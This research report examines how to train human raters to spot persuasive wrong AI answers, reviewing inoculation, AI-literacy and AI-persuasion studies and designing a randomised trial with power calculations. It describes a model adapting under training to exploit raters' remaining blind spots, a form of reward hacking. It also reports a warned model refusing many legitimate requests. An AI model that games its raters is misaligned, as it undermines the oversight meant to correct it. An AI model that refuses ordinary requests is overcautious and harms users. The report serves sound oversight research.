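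Van der Linden and colleagues then ran a similar campaign on Instagram. Their 19-second video warned against emotional manipulation and gave the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as an example. It reached 375,597 users in the United Kingdom aged 18 to 34. Some users later saw another made-up headline, with a two-choice question about the technique it used.

| When users answered | Correct, after watching the video | Correct, control group | Number of answers (video, control) |
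|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days later | 59.6% | 38.2% | 403, 403 |
| Five months later | 66.4% | 44.0% | 244, 432 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the short video's effect, a gain of more than 20 percentage points that was still present after five months. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month, with people born in April, July or October as the control group. That is a reasonable substitute, but in the video group they questioned only people who had watched at least half of the video, about 12% of those it reached. The control group included people who would have scrolled past it.

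People who choose to watch a video about manipulation may already be more interested in the subject or pay more attention to what they see. Those who watched were also more likely to answer the question (0.85% did, compared with 0.34% of the control group). The five-month result has the same self-selection problem, and the people who answered then were probably not the ones who had answered the first time. The YouTube study, which assigned people at random, found a much smaller benefit.

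The control group's score is also puzzling, because only 38.2% answered correctly, when guessing between two options would get about half right. Something about the question seems to have led people to the wrong answer, so the video may have helped partly by clarifying what the question was asking.

Even without these problems, the quiz would be a poor measure of accuracy, because it asked people to name a technique rather than decide whether a claim was true. Its only headline was manipulative, so a viewer who had begun to see emotional manipulation everywhere, even in neutral headlines, would still have answered correctly.

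Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that recognising a technique is only a first step. They also cite a 2024 paper by Pennycook and colleagues, whose title states that inoculation and prompts to think about accuracy improve people's ability to tell true from false "in combination but not alone". If so, people who recognise a manipulative technique may still need a reminder to ask whether the claim is true. Raters get that reminder with every item because their job is to judge whether the answer is correct, but they still need a way to work that out.

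### When the source adapts

In all of these experiments, the errors stayed the same after people had learned to spot them, but AI answers can change because developers use raters' verdicts to train the next model.

In this example, whose figures are invented, two features make wrong answers more persuasive. Raters approve 40% of wrong answers that have neither feature. Feature A, perhaps a made-up statistic, raises the approval rate by 30 percentage points, and feature B, perhaps a confident summary of expert opinion, raises it by 25. A course then teaches raters to ignore feature A completely.

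| Raters | Approve wrong answers with A | Approve wrong answers with B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 70% | 65% |
| After the course | 40% | 65% |

Before the course, the model's wrong answers mostly contain A, because A earned the most approval in training. The organiser tests the raters on a set of these answers and finds that false approval has fallen from 70% to 40%, so the course looks like a great success.

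The developer then collects new verdicts from the trained raters and fits a new reward model to them. Since the raters no longer approve answers with A but still approve answers with B, the reward model gives higher scores to answers with B, and further training of the AI makes those answers more common. When most wrong answers contain B, the raters approve 65% of them. They approved 70% before the course, so the real gain is 5 points.

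The optimisation favours any feature that still raises false approval, including features nobody has noticed. A second course on feature B would help, but if a third feature raises false approval by 20 points, the two courses together would have reduced false approval by only 10 points. The organiser could keep writing new lessons and still see very little improvement in the answers that raters face.

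The loss depends on the assumption that the model uses one feature at a time. If a wrong answer could contain both features and their effects added up, raters would approve 95% of such answers before the course and 65% after it, so the full gain of 30 points would remain. In practice the effects probably overlap, because a rater already convinced by the statistic can't be convinced again by the summary. The gain would then be between 5 and 30 points.

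A model's adaptation to trained raters can also be good. If raters become hard enough to fool, the easiest way for the model to get their approval may be to answer correctly. This is most likely on questions the model is able to answer, because on questions beyond its ability, training the model can only make its answers look better.

### Does a checking procedure carry further?

A course that teaches a checking procedure might lose less of its benefit when errors change. Suppose that raters in the same illustration learn to find the main claim and look it up, and that they then catch half of the wrong answers they would otherwise have approved. False approval falls from 70% to 35% for answers with A, and from 65% to 32.5% for answers with B. The improvement lasts because switching from A to B no longer raises the model's rate of false approval.

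The detective game offers some support. It taught people the names of biases and also how to test an idea. In one exercise, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, and players have to find out whether the honey was responsible. The right method is to bake it again without honey and keep everything else the same. The same method can be used to test a drug, an advertisement or a line of code.

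The video gave examples of biases and general advice on avoiding them, but no practice or personal feedback. Afterwards, its viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases, compared with 59 for the players. But the viewers' own bias had fallen by only 19%, compared with 46% for the players, so people can evidently recognise a bias without avoiding it. Eight weeks later, the reductions were 20% for the viewers and 35% for the players. The game was also twice as long as the video and included practice and feedback, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from teaching a method.

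The racing case suggests the same thing, because students could solve it by looking for evidence against their first idea, which the game had taught them to do. The lie-detection research does too, because people benefited more from studying what a speaker said than from watching how the speaker behaved. Neither directly compares a procedure with a list of warning signs.

*Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making* (2019), however, includes one study of "consider the opposite", a simple procedure in which people ask themselves why their first judgment might be wrong. The study found no effect on decisions. Asking why a judgment might be wrong may not be enough if people have no way to find out.

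Teaching raters a procedure for checking answers seems the better choice for errors that a course can't predict, though the case for it rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Raters still need different checks for different kinds of claim, because looking up quotations won't reveal a mistake in arithmetic.

A model can also adapt to a checking procedure. Its errors may then occur in claims that take too long to look up, or in places raters don't usually check. Something similar happened in Wen's programming task, where wrong programs passed the raters' simple tests. Varying the tests and including unusual inputs as well as obvious ones would make this adaptation harder.

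## Has any training been shown to protect people against persuasive AI output?

Most of the training described so far taught people to judge job performance, news headlines, phishing emails or human liars. A direct test of training for AI answers would train raters, wait a few weeks, give them a mix of right answers and persuasive wrong ones, and count both false approvals and false rejections. None of the trials below did all of this, and a limited search for newer trials found none that measured false approvals by trained raters after a delay.

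Four studies each cover part of this question. Puppart and Aru counted how often students accepted wrong answers from ChatGPT (*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, 2025). Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested school pupils two days after a workshop (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). Fan, Ge and colleagues taught adults how developers train language models, then had a chatbot try to persuade them (*Train Yourself as an LLM*, 2026). Spearing, Gile and colleagues tried to lower readers' trust in AI before they read a misleading article (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, 2025).

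| Study | Training | AI output | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | A text that took about four minutes to read | Right and wrong solutions to maths puzzles | Whether students used each solution | None |
| Clerc and colleagues | A two-hour workshop | Chatbot answers to science questions | Whether pupils thought an answer was correct, and what they did next | Two days |
| Fan and colleagues | A 15-minute role-playing tutorial | A conversation with a persuasive chatbot | Whether people agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel | None |
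| Spearing and colleagues | An inoculation against trusting AI-generated information | A misleading article | The article's influence on readers' reasoning | Abstract doesn't state it |

### Reading about ChatGPT's weaknesses

Puppart and Aru's experiment comes closest to measuring false approval. They gave 36 Estonian students in their final year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right, and the other four looked trustworthy at first but contained errors a careful reader could find. For each puzzle, students either used ChatGPT's solution or picked an answer themselves.

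Before the puzzles, the researchers randomly assigned each student one of two texts to read. The longer text explained how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes. The shorter text only introduced ChatGPT and its strengths.

| Text | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Longer (19 students) | 48.7% | 36.8% |
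| Shorter (17 students) | 55.9% | 19.1% |

The difference in false approval was not significant. With so few students, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. But the increase in false rejection was significant. Calculated from these averages, d′ was about 0.37 for students who had read the longer text and 0.73 for the control group. Students who had read the longer text correctly decided whether to use ChatGPT's solution on 57% of the puzzles, compared with 63% for the control group.

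The study is too small to prove that the longer text harmed students' judgment, but it gives no sign that the text helped. Puppart and Aru excluded five people who spent less than 30 seconds on that text, which probably favoured the trained group by removing some of its least careful readers.

Students who spent longer on the solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were right or wrong. The researchers take the result for wrong solutions as evidence that over-reliance comes from fast thinking, but the slower students may just have preferred to solve the puzzles themselves. The longer text did not make students spend more time on their decisions.

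The experiment's design could have encouraged students to reject ChatGPT's solutions. When a student rejected one, they saw a list of possible answers that never included ChatGPT's answer. A student who noticed this might have concluded that ChatGPT was usually wrong. Both groups saw these lists, but the trained students rejected more solutions and so had more chances to notice.

Earlier experiments had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text about AI made people less likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject right advice. In a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, a short warning that an AI model performs worse on unfamiliar data made people less likely to over-rely on it. The warning told people when to expect mistakes, which is more useful than telling them that mistakes happen. But both experiments used simulated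 AI systems, and people may respond differently to a language model's fluent explanations.

### A workshop tested two days later

Clerc and colleagues worked with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. In a workshop, pupils learned how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. They then practised in small groups. For each task, they predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

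Two days later, these pupils and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Unknown to the pupils, half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

When they had used a poor prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their judgments of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also matched the quality of the prompts more closely. Their own final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

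These results don't show whether pupils became better at detecting wrong answers. To protect privacy, the researchers did not keep the conversations, so they could not compare a pupil's verdict with the answer the pupil saw. They judged answer quality by prompt quality instead, after checking that poor prompts generally led to poor answers. A pupil who had learned that vague prompts get bad answers might have marked an answer down because of the prompt, without finding anything wrong with the answer. This habit would not help a rater much, because a model can give a persuasive wrong answer to a clear question.

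The comparison of verdicts also covered only cases where pupils had accepted the suggested prompt. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts and the control group accepted 66.7%, so the two groups judged different sets of answers. The groups may have differed from the start, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test.

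Follow-up questions may be useful for raters who can talk to the model, but they also give it another chance to defend a mistake. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who talked with an assistant that was always wrong did not learn from the conversations that it was unreliable. A rater should therefore use a follow-up question to get something checkable, such as the line of the passage that supports a claim, and then look it up.

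### Playing the part of a language model

Fan and colleagues built a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people act as a language model going through training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers, and choose between two responses to earn a higher score from a reward model. After each choice, they see whether they did well and read a short explanation. The tutorial also covers manipulation. In one exercise, people generate persuasive messages about losing weight, much as players of Bad News produce misleading posts.

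The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for donations to the charity Save the Children. The second tried to get money by any means, without giving a specific cause. The third helped people book a hotel and promoted certain hotels as "Featured". A person counted as persuaded if they agreed to pay or chose a promoted hotel.

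People who had taken the tutorial had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (p = .045). In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause, which is odds of 0.324/0.676, or 0.48. Lowering those odds by 42% gives 0.28, which corresponds to about 22% of people, or about a third fewer than in the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 66% lower odds, so the true benefit could be large or almost nothing.

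The researchers told participants in advance that the payments were hypothetical and asked them to act as though they were real. People may be more careful with their own savings, or more willing to refuse a charity when refusing affects no one.

Resistance rose in all three situations, including the appeal for Save the Children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation. But they also see signs of discernment, because among people who agreed to pay, the tutorial group promised more to the charity than the control group did ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61).

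These averages are weak evidence because they leave out everyone who refused to pay. For example, if the tutorial led people who would have given the charity a small amount to give nothing, the average gift would rise even though nobody gave more.

People who had taken the tutorial also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. The researchers find this encouraging because they consider the hotel recommendation an ethical form of persuasion. But when they classified the chatbots' tactics, they found that the hotel chatbot most often used biased presentation of information and appeals to scarcity. The higher ratings could therefore mean that people missed these tactics.

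None of the decisions had a correct answer. Someone who refuses to donate to Save the Children hasn't made a mistake, and someone who picks a promoted hotel may have found a good one. The experiment therefore measures how often people comply with a chatbot, not how often they approve wrong answers.

How the tutorial worked is also unclear. It raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings did not predict who would resist persuasion. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, and trust did not predict resistance either. Clerc and colleagues likewise found almost no relationship between pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their performance on the science problems. Asking raters after a course how well they understand AI will therefore show little about how well they judge its answers.

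Simulated raters aren't a good substitute for people either. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when it ran the no-cause money task with another AI model as the target. The rate among people in the control group was 32.4%.

### Distrusting AI as a source

In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, Spearing and colleagues tested an inoculation that targeted the source of information rather than its content. A misleading article influenced readers' reasoning whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. The inoculation lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence.

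A standard disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect in the first experiment. In the second, debunking the article after people had read it reduced its influence, and combining debunking with the inoculation eliminated that influence.

The inoculation may therefore have added something, but it worked only alongside a correction. Whoever wrote that correction had to know already what was wrong with the article, and finding that out is usually the rater's job. For raters, the result supports feedback on known-answer items more than it supports warnings about AI.

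General distrust of AI does little to help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, because they know that an AI wrote all of them. An instruction to check the answers may be more useful than a warning to be wary, such as the disclaimer in Spearing's experiment. Puppart and Aru describe a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which explicit reminders to verify a language model's information led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject fewer right ones.

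Training people to recognise machine-written text has a similar weakness. Clark and colleagues found that people often could not distinguish text from GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, from human writing, according to *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). Loth and colleagues collected 918 judgments of short news texts from 154 people, who used one slider to rate whether a human or a machine had written the text and another to rate whether it was legitimate or fake. On average, human and AI texts received similar ratings on both sliders.

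In Loth and colleagues' study, people's average ratings moved towards "human-written" over the first few items and then levelled off. Loth and colleagues suggest that people learned to detect AI text during the session, but the change shows only that they became more willing to attribute a text to a human, which doesn't mean they were right more often. The study also had no control group.

Even perfect detection of AI text would be a poor way to find errors. Suppose an AI wrote 50 of 100 texts and people wrote the rest, and 10 of the AI texts and 5 of the human ones are wrong. A reader who identifies and rejects every AI text will catch 10 of the 15 wrong texts but also throw out 40 of the 85 right ones. When an AI has written all the texts, as in most rating work, detecting AI text doesn't separate right from wrong.

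Researchers have also tried prebunking on language models. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices, such as fake payment requests, and simulated tools for acting on them. A simple warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models, and prebunks that included misleading examples and refutations did no better. The warning also led to refusals of legitimate requests. With it, Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 7% of the harmful actions instead of 29%, but also only 48% of the legitimate ones instead of 89%. If each refusal counts as a rejection, the model's d′ fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, so the warning made it more reluctant to act but no better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones.

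### Practising on an AI that makes mistakes

In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) argues that people might learn more from being misled by an AI than from reading that it can mislead them, and describes an online course based on this idea. Learners use AI models on increasingly important tasks, encounter the models' mistakes, and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, verify it or pass it to an expert. He expects them to trust AI too much at first, lose that trust after a failure that has consequences for them, and eventually trust AI for some tasks but not others.

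Komissarov bases this on inoculation theory and on what he has seen among his own students. He says nobody has tested the approach for AI. It is plausible, since Sagarin and colleagues found that people resisted deceptive advertisements better after learning that they had been fooled themselves. Puppart and Aru's screenshots of ChatGPT's mistakes are not a fair test of the idea, because the errors had not fooled any of the students who saw them.

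Everyday use of AI probably won't provide this experience. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs or decisions. People can't learn from mistakes they don't discover, so raters would need known-answer items with feedback.

This kind of practice can also make people too distrustful of AI answers. Puppart and Aru cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake avoided it afterwards, even when it was right. This is another reason to include right answers in the practice.

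If raters use an AI tool to help them check answers, the organiser should also test them without it. MIT News links to coverage of a study in which people who relied on AI to verify facts became 15% worse at detecting fake news on their own. The researchers also found that an AI engages people in learning better when it asks them questions than when it gives them direct answers. A practice tool could therefore ask a rater which claim the answer depends on and where the evidence for it is before revealing the verdict.

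### How persuasive is the AI in the test?

Training that works against a weak persuader may not be enough against a strong one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then gave a new rating. The table shows how much the conversation changed their opinions, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

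| Persuader | Change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

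In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children, whereas the payments in Fan and colleagues' experiment were not real. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speed and length, the number of factual claims in a typical conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed people's minds more.

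Accuracy mattered much less. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that listeners seemed largely unable to tell the two apart.

These listeners had no training, no source to check against and no reason to look for mistakes, so paid raters with a passage in front of them might do better. The listeners were also forming opinions about policy, where changing one's mind is not necessarily an error, so the experiments don't provide a false approval rate. But they show that people can find a conversation informative without noticing which parts are untrue, which would make false claims in an AI's answer hard for a rater to catch by impression alone.

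Knowing more about the issue offered little protection. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people with relatively high knowledge of the issue and 7.0 points among those with relatively low knowledge.

The number of claims also affects how well a checking procedure works. Suppose a rater has time to check six claims and exactly one claim in the conversation is false. If the rater picks claims at random, the chance of checking the false one is 50% with 12 claims but only 16% with 37. Raters who first work out which claim the answer depends on should do better, but a course that uses short practice answers won't test whether they can still find that claim in a long one.

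A more persuasive model can cancel out a course's benefit even if the course still works. Suppose that raters' resistance to persuasion follows a bell curve, that a model's wrong answers fool 50% of untrained raters, and that a course increases resistance by half a standard deviation. The wrong answers would then fool 31% of trained raters. A newer model that is more persuasive by one standard deviation would fool 84% of untrained raters and 69% of trained ones. The course would still prevent some mistakes, but trained raters would approve more wrong answers than untrained raters did with the old model. This can happen even if the developer never trains the new model on the raters' verdicts.

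The existing tests of training may therefore be too easy. Fan's chatbots ran on ChatGPT-4o, which also produced the wrong solutions in Puppart and Aru's experiment. In Hackenburg's experiments, the newer Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. To find out whether a course protects raters, an organiser should test them on wrong answers from the most persuasive model they will face, at the length that model normally writes.

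Organisers could also make the answers less overwhelming by limiting the AI's speed and length. These limits reduced its effect on people's opinions by nearly a third, without any training for the listeners. A length limit might help raters in a similar way, though nobody has tested this on right and wrong answers. Too strict a limit could remove the evidence that raters need to confirm a correct answer.

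When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect ratings, because raters record their verdicts immediately after reading an answer, when its influence is strongest.

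## How would a team set up such training and find out whether it works?

Suppose a company employs 280 raters to judge whether AI answers are correct. The answers are about 600 words long, and raters have the source documents and six minutes for each one. On hidden checks, they approve 45% of wrong answers and reject 15% of right ones. The company is considering a half-day course and wants to know whether to include inoculation. These figures are invented, but they are enough to work out what the course and a fair test of it would require.

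### Three banks of items

The company needs known-answer items for three purposes and should keep them in separate banks:

- **Teaching items.** Raters judge these during the course, then see the correct verdict and an explanation.
- **Monitoring items.** The company hides these among ordinary work and replaces them regularly, before raters can pass the answers around.
- **The sealed test.** Raters see these only when they take the test. The people who write the course shouldn't see them at all, or they may teach to the test without meaning to.

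*EduPanel* (2026) offers a model for the monitoring items. Twelve people with teaching experience scored lesson videos, then scored them again with an AI's scores to help them. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that looked like its ordinary output, and had checked that raters could verify each error from the video. They told raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. The final analysis compared 26 planted errors with 80 correct scores.

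Each bank needs equal numbers of four kinds of answer:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Makes a good impression** | Plainly right | Wrong but convincing |
| **Makes a poor impression** | Right but poorly presented | Plainly wrong |

A rater who judges only by presentation would score 100% on a test of plainly right and plainly wrong answers. If the test had equal numbers of convincing right, unconvincing right, convincing wrong and unconvincing wrong answers, the same rater would score 50%, no better than guessing. Oliveira and colleagues found that fluent language and the way an answer cites its sources can hide factual mistakes, so some of the convincing wrong answers should have tidy references. They also found that the errors vary with the task, so the test should cover every kind of question the raters handle.

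To sort the answers, the company can ask ten raters who won't take part in the trial to judge them under normal conditions. A wrong answer counts as convincing if at least six of them approve it. Some answers will get six approvals by luck, and later raters will approve those less often. If the company only compared results from before and after the course, it could mistake that drop for an effect of the course. It can avoid this mistake by comparing the trained raters with untrained raters who judge the same answers.

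The company also needs to leave whole families of error out of the teaching bank. A family is a group of mistakes that the same check would expose. The course might cover invented evidence, misleading quotations and arithmetic errors, while the sealed test also includes outdated facts, arguments that omit a case, and answers to a slightly different question. If trained raters beat untrained ones on the families left out of the course, the training has transferred. Comparing trained raters' scores on taught and untaught families would be less informative, because the untaught ones may be harder.

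The wrong answers should come from the model that raters currently judge, because older items contain an older model's mistakes. When a new model arrives, the company should collect a new set. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly argues that repeating an experiment with a new sample of items guards against results that depend on quirks of the original ones. A few old items are still worth keeping for comparison. If raters do as well as before on those but worse on the new ones, the answers have probably become harder to judge.

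### A trial with three groups

A computer randomly assigns each rater to one of three groups, which researchers call the arms of a trial:

- **Usual instructions.** Raters reread the existing guidelines and judge some practice items without feedback.
- **Training with feedback.** Raters learn a checking procedure and practise it on the teaching items.
- **Training with feedback plus inoculation.** Raters take the same course, along with a 20-minute inoculation lesson on persuasive errors.

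The company pays everyone for the same number of hours. The group without inoculation spends the extra 20 minutes on a neutral lesson, such as how to use the rating software.

Raters should take the course individually, which worked as well as group training in Raczynski's experiment. People who train together may pick up the same habits from their trainer, so their results are not fully independent. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly assigns four classes of 30 students may provide only as much information as 40 to 60 independent students.

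Raters take one test right after the course and another about a month later, with no refresher in between. Each test has 40 answers, ten of each kind, and takes about four hours. The company divides a sealed bank of 160 answers into four sets of 40, and each rater gets a different set each time. Every set appears equally often in each group and at each test, so differences in difficulty between sets balance out.

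A randomly chosen half of each group skips the first test, because research on inoculation has shown that an early test can itself strengthen a lesson. If the course's benefit after a month appears only among raters who took the first test, the company should make that test a permanent part of the course.

The team continues monitoring throughout the month but gives nobody feedback on the hidden items, because that feedback would partly train the group that received the usual instructions.

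### Separating suspicion from discernment

The company should report false approval, false rejection and d′ separately for each group. When d′ is calculated for one rater at a time, it has no finite value if the rater rejects every wrong answer or none of the right ones. This will happen often in a short test. For example, a rater who rejects 5% of right answers has a 36% chance of rejecting none out of 20.

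Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend fitting one statistical model to everybody's verdicts instead. Such a mixed model uses information from the whole group to steady the estimate for each person. A simple version for comparing one course with the usual instructions is

z(probability of rejecting) = b₀ + b₁W + b₂T + b₃WT + rater + item,

where W is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and T is 1 for a trained rater and 0 for an untrained one. The last two terms allow some raters to be stricter than others and some answers to look worse than others.

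The untrained raters' d′ is b₁, about 1.16 in this example. The change in d′ after training is b₃, and b₂ measures how much more inclined trained raters are to reject right answers. If the course lowers false approval from 45% to 35% and false rejection stays at 15%, b₂ is 0 and b₃ is about 0.26, so discernment has improved. If false rejection instead rises to 22%, b₂ is about 0.26 and b₃ is roughly 0, so raters reject more answers, right and wrong, without discerning better.

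### How many raters does the trial need?

The company must first decide how large an improvement would justify the course. Naqvi and colleagues advise choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice, since published effects are often exaggerated. Suppose the company chooses a fall in false approval from 45% to 35%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size if it is real, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none.

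If every judgment were independent, the number of judgments of wrong answers in each group would need to be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. Here this is 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2275) / 0.01, or about 373.

Nineteen raters judging 20 wrong answers each would be enough if all the judgments were independent, but a lenient rater tends to be lenient on every answer. The intraclass correlation measures this dependence as the share of total variation that comes from differences between raters. If it is 0.1 and the average false approval rate is 45%, about two thirds of raters would have personal rates between 29% and 61%.

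To allow for this, the company multiplies the number of judgments by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9,

where m is the number of wrong answers each rater judges and ICC is the intraclass correlation. The trial then needs about 1,080 judgments, or 55 raters, in each group.

Asking each rater to judge more answers helps less than one might expect. With 40 wrong answers each, the trial would still need 46 raters per group. *Power contours* (2019) describes a way to balance the two costs, which is to choose the design with the lowest value of N × (k + c). Here N is the number of people, k is the number of judgments each person makes, and c is the cost of adding a person, measured in judgments. Combining this with the design effect gives

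k = √[c × (1 − ICC) / ICC].

Suppose the course costs $200 per rater, and having someone judge one wrong answer and one right one costs $6. Then c is about 33 and the best k is about 17, so 20 is a sensible choice.

The company also wants to compare each course with the usual instructions and the two courses with each other. Each of these three comparisons adds another chance of a false alarm. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk by three, which raises the requirement to 73 raters per group. If a fifth of the raters leave before the second test, the company has to start with 92 per group.

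| What the calculation allows for | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| Nothing but chance in each judgment | 19 |
| Differences between raters | 55 |
| Three comparisons | 73 |
| A fifth of raters leaving | 92 |

Three groups of 92 would take up almost all of the company's 280 raters. Even this may be too few to detect a change in discernment, since detecting a rise in d′ from 1.16 to 1.42 could require about 135 raters per group, before allowing for three comparisons or for people leaving. The number would be lower if raters differ mainly in strictness, because a strict rater rejects more answers of both kinds and the difference largely cancels out in d′.

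### Why the test needs many different answers

The figure of 55 raters comes from a calculation that treats raters as a sample but ignores the choice of answers. The 20 wrong answers are a sample too, because the company wants to know whether raters will improve on thousands of others.

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows how to include both kinds of variation. When each group has different raters but judges the same answers, variation in the answers' difficulty adds little error to the comparison, because it affects all the groups equally. Variation in the benefit of training from one answer to another matters more. If that benefit has a standard deviation of S and the test uses q different wrong answers, this variation adds S²/q to the squared standard error of the result.

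The table shows the approximate chance of detecting the improvement in a single comparison at the 5% level if training reduces false approval by 10 percentage points on average and S is 20 points. Each rater still judges 20 wrong answers, but with a larger bank, different raters judge different ones.

| Different wrong answers in the test | Power with 55 raters per group | Power with unlimited raters |
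|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 61% |
| 40 | 56% | 89% |
| 80 | 67% | 99% |
| 160 | 73% | Almost 100% |

If everyone judges the same 20 wrong answers, adding raters cannot raise the statistical power above about 61%. Judd and colleagues note that researchers often overlook this limit. In one review of lie-detection research, the average study had 80 participants judge only 12 people. Judd and colleagues recommend giving different participants different items, which increases power without making anyone's test longer. The company does this with its four sets, which contain 80 wrong answers in total.

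Because these formulas are approximations, the company should also simulate the trial by generating thousands of sets of results with a known effect, analysing each one as planned, and counting how often the analysis detects the effect. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, did something similar with real data from a word-recognition experiment. Samples of 40 people and 40 words had an average power of only 41%, and the standard formulas were too optimistic.

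### If the company can't run a trial this large

The comparison between the two courses is the hardest to make. Naqvi and colleagues report that two active forms of teaching often differ by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. If inoculation lowered false approval from 35% to 30%, the company would need about 200 raters in each group to detect the difference, even if it made no other comparisons and nobody left. A company with 280 raters should therefore probably drop the third group and test one course properly. It could add inoculation in a later trial.

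Smaller teams can save money by using their monitoring records. If each rater has already judged 20 hidden wrong answers, the analysis can adjust for how lenient they were before the course. If the intraclass correlation is 0.1 and raters' habits are stable, this could reduce the number of raters needed per group from 55 to about 29.

A trial that is too small can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. With 20 raters per group, the measured fall in false approval has to be at least 11.5 points to reach significance. If the true fall is 10 points, any significant result will exaggerate it.

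### What failure would look like

| Pattern in the results | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| False approval falls, false rejection rises and d′ stays the same | Raters have become more suspicious | Correct false rejections as often as false approvals |
| Raters catch more plainly wrong answers but not more convincing ones | Raters are more careful but can't find well-hidden mistakes | Use harder teaching items |
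| Raters reject more plainly right answers but not more poorly presented ones | Raters have learned to distrust polish | Teach with more polished right answers |
| Raters improve only on the families of error they studied | The training does not transfer | Teach checks that expose more kinds of error |
| Raters improve on the first test but not after a month | Raters have forgotten the lesson or stopped using it | Add a refresher |
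| Raters improve on the sealed test but not on monitoring items | Raters don't use the procedure in ordinary work | Review time limits and pay |
| Monitoring scores rise in every group but sealed scores don't | Raters may be sharing answers | Replace the monitoring items |
| Raters improve on old items but not on the current model's answers | The model makes different mistakes now | Write new teaching items |

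Some of these patterns may appear by chance. If the company checks ten independent patterns at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. So it should choose its main outcomes in advance, such as false approval and false rejection after a month, and use a later trial to check anything else it notices.

The estimate of a course's effect on the untested half of each group will be rough. If 37 of these raters remain in each group after a month, the margin of error will be about 8 percentage points either way.

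The company should also count how many people leave each group, because uneven dropout could make a demanding course look better than it is.

### When to pay for time or expertise instead

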